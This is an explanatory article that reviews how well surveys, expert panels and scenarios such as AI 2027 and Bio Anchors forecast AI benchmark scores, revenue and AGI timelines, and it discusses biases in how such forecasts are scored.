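Alexander suspects that many respondents weren't really forecasting. They may have picked a number of years that sounded right for a fairly hard problem, regardless of when they were asked. For a milestone that AI reached in 2023, an answer of "six or seven years" would have been about right in 2016 but several years off in 2022. The answers partly fit this idea, since the typical forecast date moved three years later over the six years between the surveys. The good record of the 2016 forecasts may therefore be partly luck.

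### What people expected of 2025

*AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes a survey that 421 people answered between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. Most respondents had heard of it through the newsletter and social media posts of AI Digest, which explains AI to the public. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction. A group with such unusual views would seem more likely than most to overestimate AI.

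Epoch AI analysed the results together with the survey's organisers.

| Benchmark | Subject | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Machine learning research problems | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Software problems | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
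| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

The survey's overall forecast for FrontierMath was almost exactly right because it combined early forecasts that were too low with later ones that were too high. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model and claimed a score of about 24%. The median forecast was about 30 points too low before the announcement and about 10 points too high afterwards. If the organisers had closed the survey before Christmas, they would have reported a large underestimate.

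Part of the error on Cybench came from the survey. The organisers told respondents that the best score was 35%, unaware that a US government institute had already measured 45%. Some respondents also guessed that companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores.

The overestimate on SWE-bench Verified may be due more to flaws in the test than to the models. Epoch AI doubted that faulty problems had held scores down, because it thought only 5% to 10% of the problems were faulty, but OpenAI's audit later put the share at 16% or more. If so, the forecast of 88% was higher than a system could be expected to score without cheating.

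Other results are uncertain too. OSWorld's makers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, and Epoch AI first reported a score of 66.3%, then corrected it to 72.6%. The RE-Bench result covers only five of the seven tasks.

One question asked whether OpenAI would rate a model as a high risk for helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The median respondent gave this a 30% chance. In April 2025 the company replaced its rating system, and Binksmith and colleagues wrote in May that the question would resolve as ambiguous. It resolved "yes" at the end of the year, so the median forecast, which would have gone unscored, received a score of 1.7 bits of surprise. The only things that had changed were the models and how the organisers interpreted the question.

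Respondents did worse at predicting AI's effects outside the laboratory. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Some of the error came from the survey's outdated baseline, which put current revenue at $4.7 billion when it was about $6.4 billion. But revenue then grew almost fivefold, and many respondents had expected it only to double or triple, which would have given at most about $19 billion even from the correct baseline.

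But they overestimated public concern. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, and only about 0.6% did.

Some respondents also gave ranges they were 80% sure would contain the result. These ranges contained it 87% of the time for SWE-bench Verified but only 58% of the time for revenue. The average over seven questions was about 77%, which is encouragingly close to 80%. But the hundreds of ranges all concerned the same seven outcomes, so they are much weaker evidence of good calibration than their number suggests.

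People who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted higher benchmark scores than other respondents did, but their predictions were not significantly more or less accurate (p = 0.39). At least in this survey, someone's accuracy on next year's benchmarks is little evidence for or against their date for human-level AI.

### Forecasts that events overtook

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes a three-year panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public, who answer new questions every month. In late 2025 the panel forecast the best score AI would reach on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33% within weeks of the survey closing, matching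 the median expert's forecast for 2030.

This error is less dramatic in light of a reader's comment that the test had only 15 problems, so each one moves the score by nearly 7 points. At the time of the survey, the four best models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. GPT-5.2 solved five. The experts' forecast of 14% amounts to about two problems, so they missed by about three. That was still a clear underestimate, because the question can no longer resolve below 33%.

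In April and May 2026, the panel forecast the longest time horizon at 80% success that METR would report by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR reported a horizon of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. This exceeded the public's median and was close to the other two, with more than seven months left in the year.

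In 2022 the superforecasters had expected slower AI progress than the experts did, but now their median date for an 80% horizon of eight hours was 2028, while the experts' was 2030. The panel also forecast when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive, defining it as AI that outperforms very good professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Both groups' median dates were around 2050, assuming AGI arrives before 2100, and nobody will be able to score those forecasts for a long time.

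Bad wording can spoil a forecast, as an earlier question to the panel shows. Panellists estimated what share of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that progress had been slow, moderate or rapid. FRI at first reported the answers as if they were the probabilities of each kind of progress. But somebody who is certain that progress will be moderate may still expect a quarter of the panel to call it rapid. FRI revised its report after critics explained this error. The forum post *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s…* (2025) added that even the slow scenario described something close to AGI, so a real sceptic had no suitable answer.

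### Forecasters who grade themselves

The AI Futures Project published its *AI 2027* scenario in April 2025. In its own assessment, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the project concluded that progress on the scenario's quantitative measures had been about 65% as fast as predicted.

| Measure | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
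| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

The best SWE-bench score had been 72% at the start, so it rose by only 2.5 of the 13 points in the prediction.

The overall grade depends on several choices. The 65% comes from averaging over categories of prediction. Averaging over single predictions gives 75%, and taking their median gives 84%, because seven of the 15 concern computing power, which grew roughly on schedule. To its credit, the project chose the lowest of these three grades. For time horizons, the pace is 104% when measured against a typical fast run of the project's forecasting model, but 66% when measured against the curve the project originally published, which contained an error.

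The AI Futures Project also lowered its estimate of how much AI had been speeding up research in early 2025, partly because of METR's trial with programmers. By the new estimate, actual progress was behind the scenario from the start. Replying to a reader, the project said this arguably made the grade too harsh.

By August 2026, the project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put the pace of progress at 70% to 90% of the scenario's. The increase is not a reliable measure of how far progress had caught up, because the project had meanwhile dropped its old predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025. The update lists public interest in AI as the scenario's biggest quantitative error and reports that China had not merged its AI projects as the scenario described.

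The descriptive predictions are harder to grade. The project judged most of them to be on pace, but one reader asked how often a company must update a model for "frequently" to be right, and noted that the project had graded the size of the leading company's advantage without saying which company was in the lead. A deeper problem is that a scenario describes one course of events without giving it a probability, so no proper scoring rule can apply to it. A pace of 65% measures how far events lagged behind the scenario, but not how wrong anyone was to believe it.

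The State of AI Report, an annual review, grades its own forecasts. Of 69 it made between 2018 and 2025, it counts 33 as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong. Because the forecasts didn't include probabilities, the 48% success rate could mean that they were bold or that they were poor.

*Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard* (2026) is an outsider's assessment of *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay that predicted AGI by 2027. The scorecard rates three of the essay's major predictions as on track, two as open, two as too early to judge, and one, that open-source models would fade, as clearly wrong. The grader also stated in advance what evidence would reverse each verdict, which few of the other graders did.

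### Right about the chips, wrong about the algorithms

*Biological Anchors*, written by the researcher Ajeya Cotra in 2020, was for some years the best-known forecast of when AGI would arrive. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train an AGI, partly by comparison with the human brain, and how fast that computation would become available. Her median date for AGI was in the early 2050s.

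Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* uses a 2025 report card by John Crox to compare Ajeya Cotra's assumptions with later data. She was nearly right about how quickly companies would increase their spending and computation would get cheaper. But she expected better algorithms to make training about 30% more efficient each year, and the later estimate is 200%. Compounded over five years, those rates would make training 3.7 and 243 times as efficient, respectively.

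Cotra's main source on algorithmic progress was a study of six image-recognition models. It found that the computation needed for a fixed result had halved every 16 months, an improvement of nearly 70% a year. She adjusted the figure downwards because she thought progress on AGI would be slower than on such a narrow task. Later research found that algorithms improve faster on hard tasks, where researchers have more left to discover. Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other part of her model.

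This shows why it helps to publish the assumptions behind a forecast. Nobody can score a date in the 2050s yet. The blog's verdict that the date is too late rests on what people in the field now expect, and they could also be wrong. But people could check the yearly rates within five years, and doing so showed which assumption had failed.

### Do forecasters always underestimate AI?

Forecasts about AI have sometimes been too high. Researchers in 2016 expected too much of robots and game-playing programs. *AI 2027* and the respondents to the AI Digest survey both predicted higher scores on SWE-bench Verified than AI systems achieved, and the respondents also overestimated public concern about AI. Experts in METR's trial predicted that AI would save programmers a lot of time, but it slowed them down.

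The results for MATH, MMLU and the olympiad support the more careful claim that forecasters tend to underestimate how fast language models improve on benchmarks. The later results for Cybench and LiveCodeBench Pro also support it, but the evidence is weaker for forecasts made after 2022. In the AI Digest survey, five of the seven numerical results were above the median forecast, two of them only slightly. If forecasters were unbiased and the results independent, at least five of the seven would be above the median 23% of the time.

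Forecast errors also depend on the kind of question. The best score so far on a fixed benchmark can't fall, which limits how much too high a forecast can be. When the best score on MATH was 7% and the forecast was 13%, the forecast could be at most 6 points too high, but it could be 87 points too low. Averaging such errors will tend to make forecasters look too pessimistic about progress even if their probabilities were sensible. If they were, their medians should still be too low only half the time, so counting how many forecasts were too low and how many were too high is a fairer test than averaging the errors.

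Organisers also tend to choose benchmarks on which models still do badly and they hope to see progress. If they asked more often about household robots or time saved at work, they might collect more overestimates. But forecasters can underestimate real-world outcomes too. Even very enthusiastic forecasters guessed about half the true figure for revenue.

Underestimates can also be identified sooner. The expert who said that models would reach 33% on LiveCodeBench Pro by 2030 was shown to be too pessimistic within weeks, but an expert who said 95% can't be shown to be too optimistic until 2030 is over. Anyone who collects failed forecasts before their deadlines will therefore find mostly pessimistic ones. To avoid this, a scorer can wait for each deadline and then count every forecast that was due.
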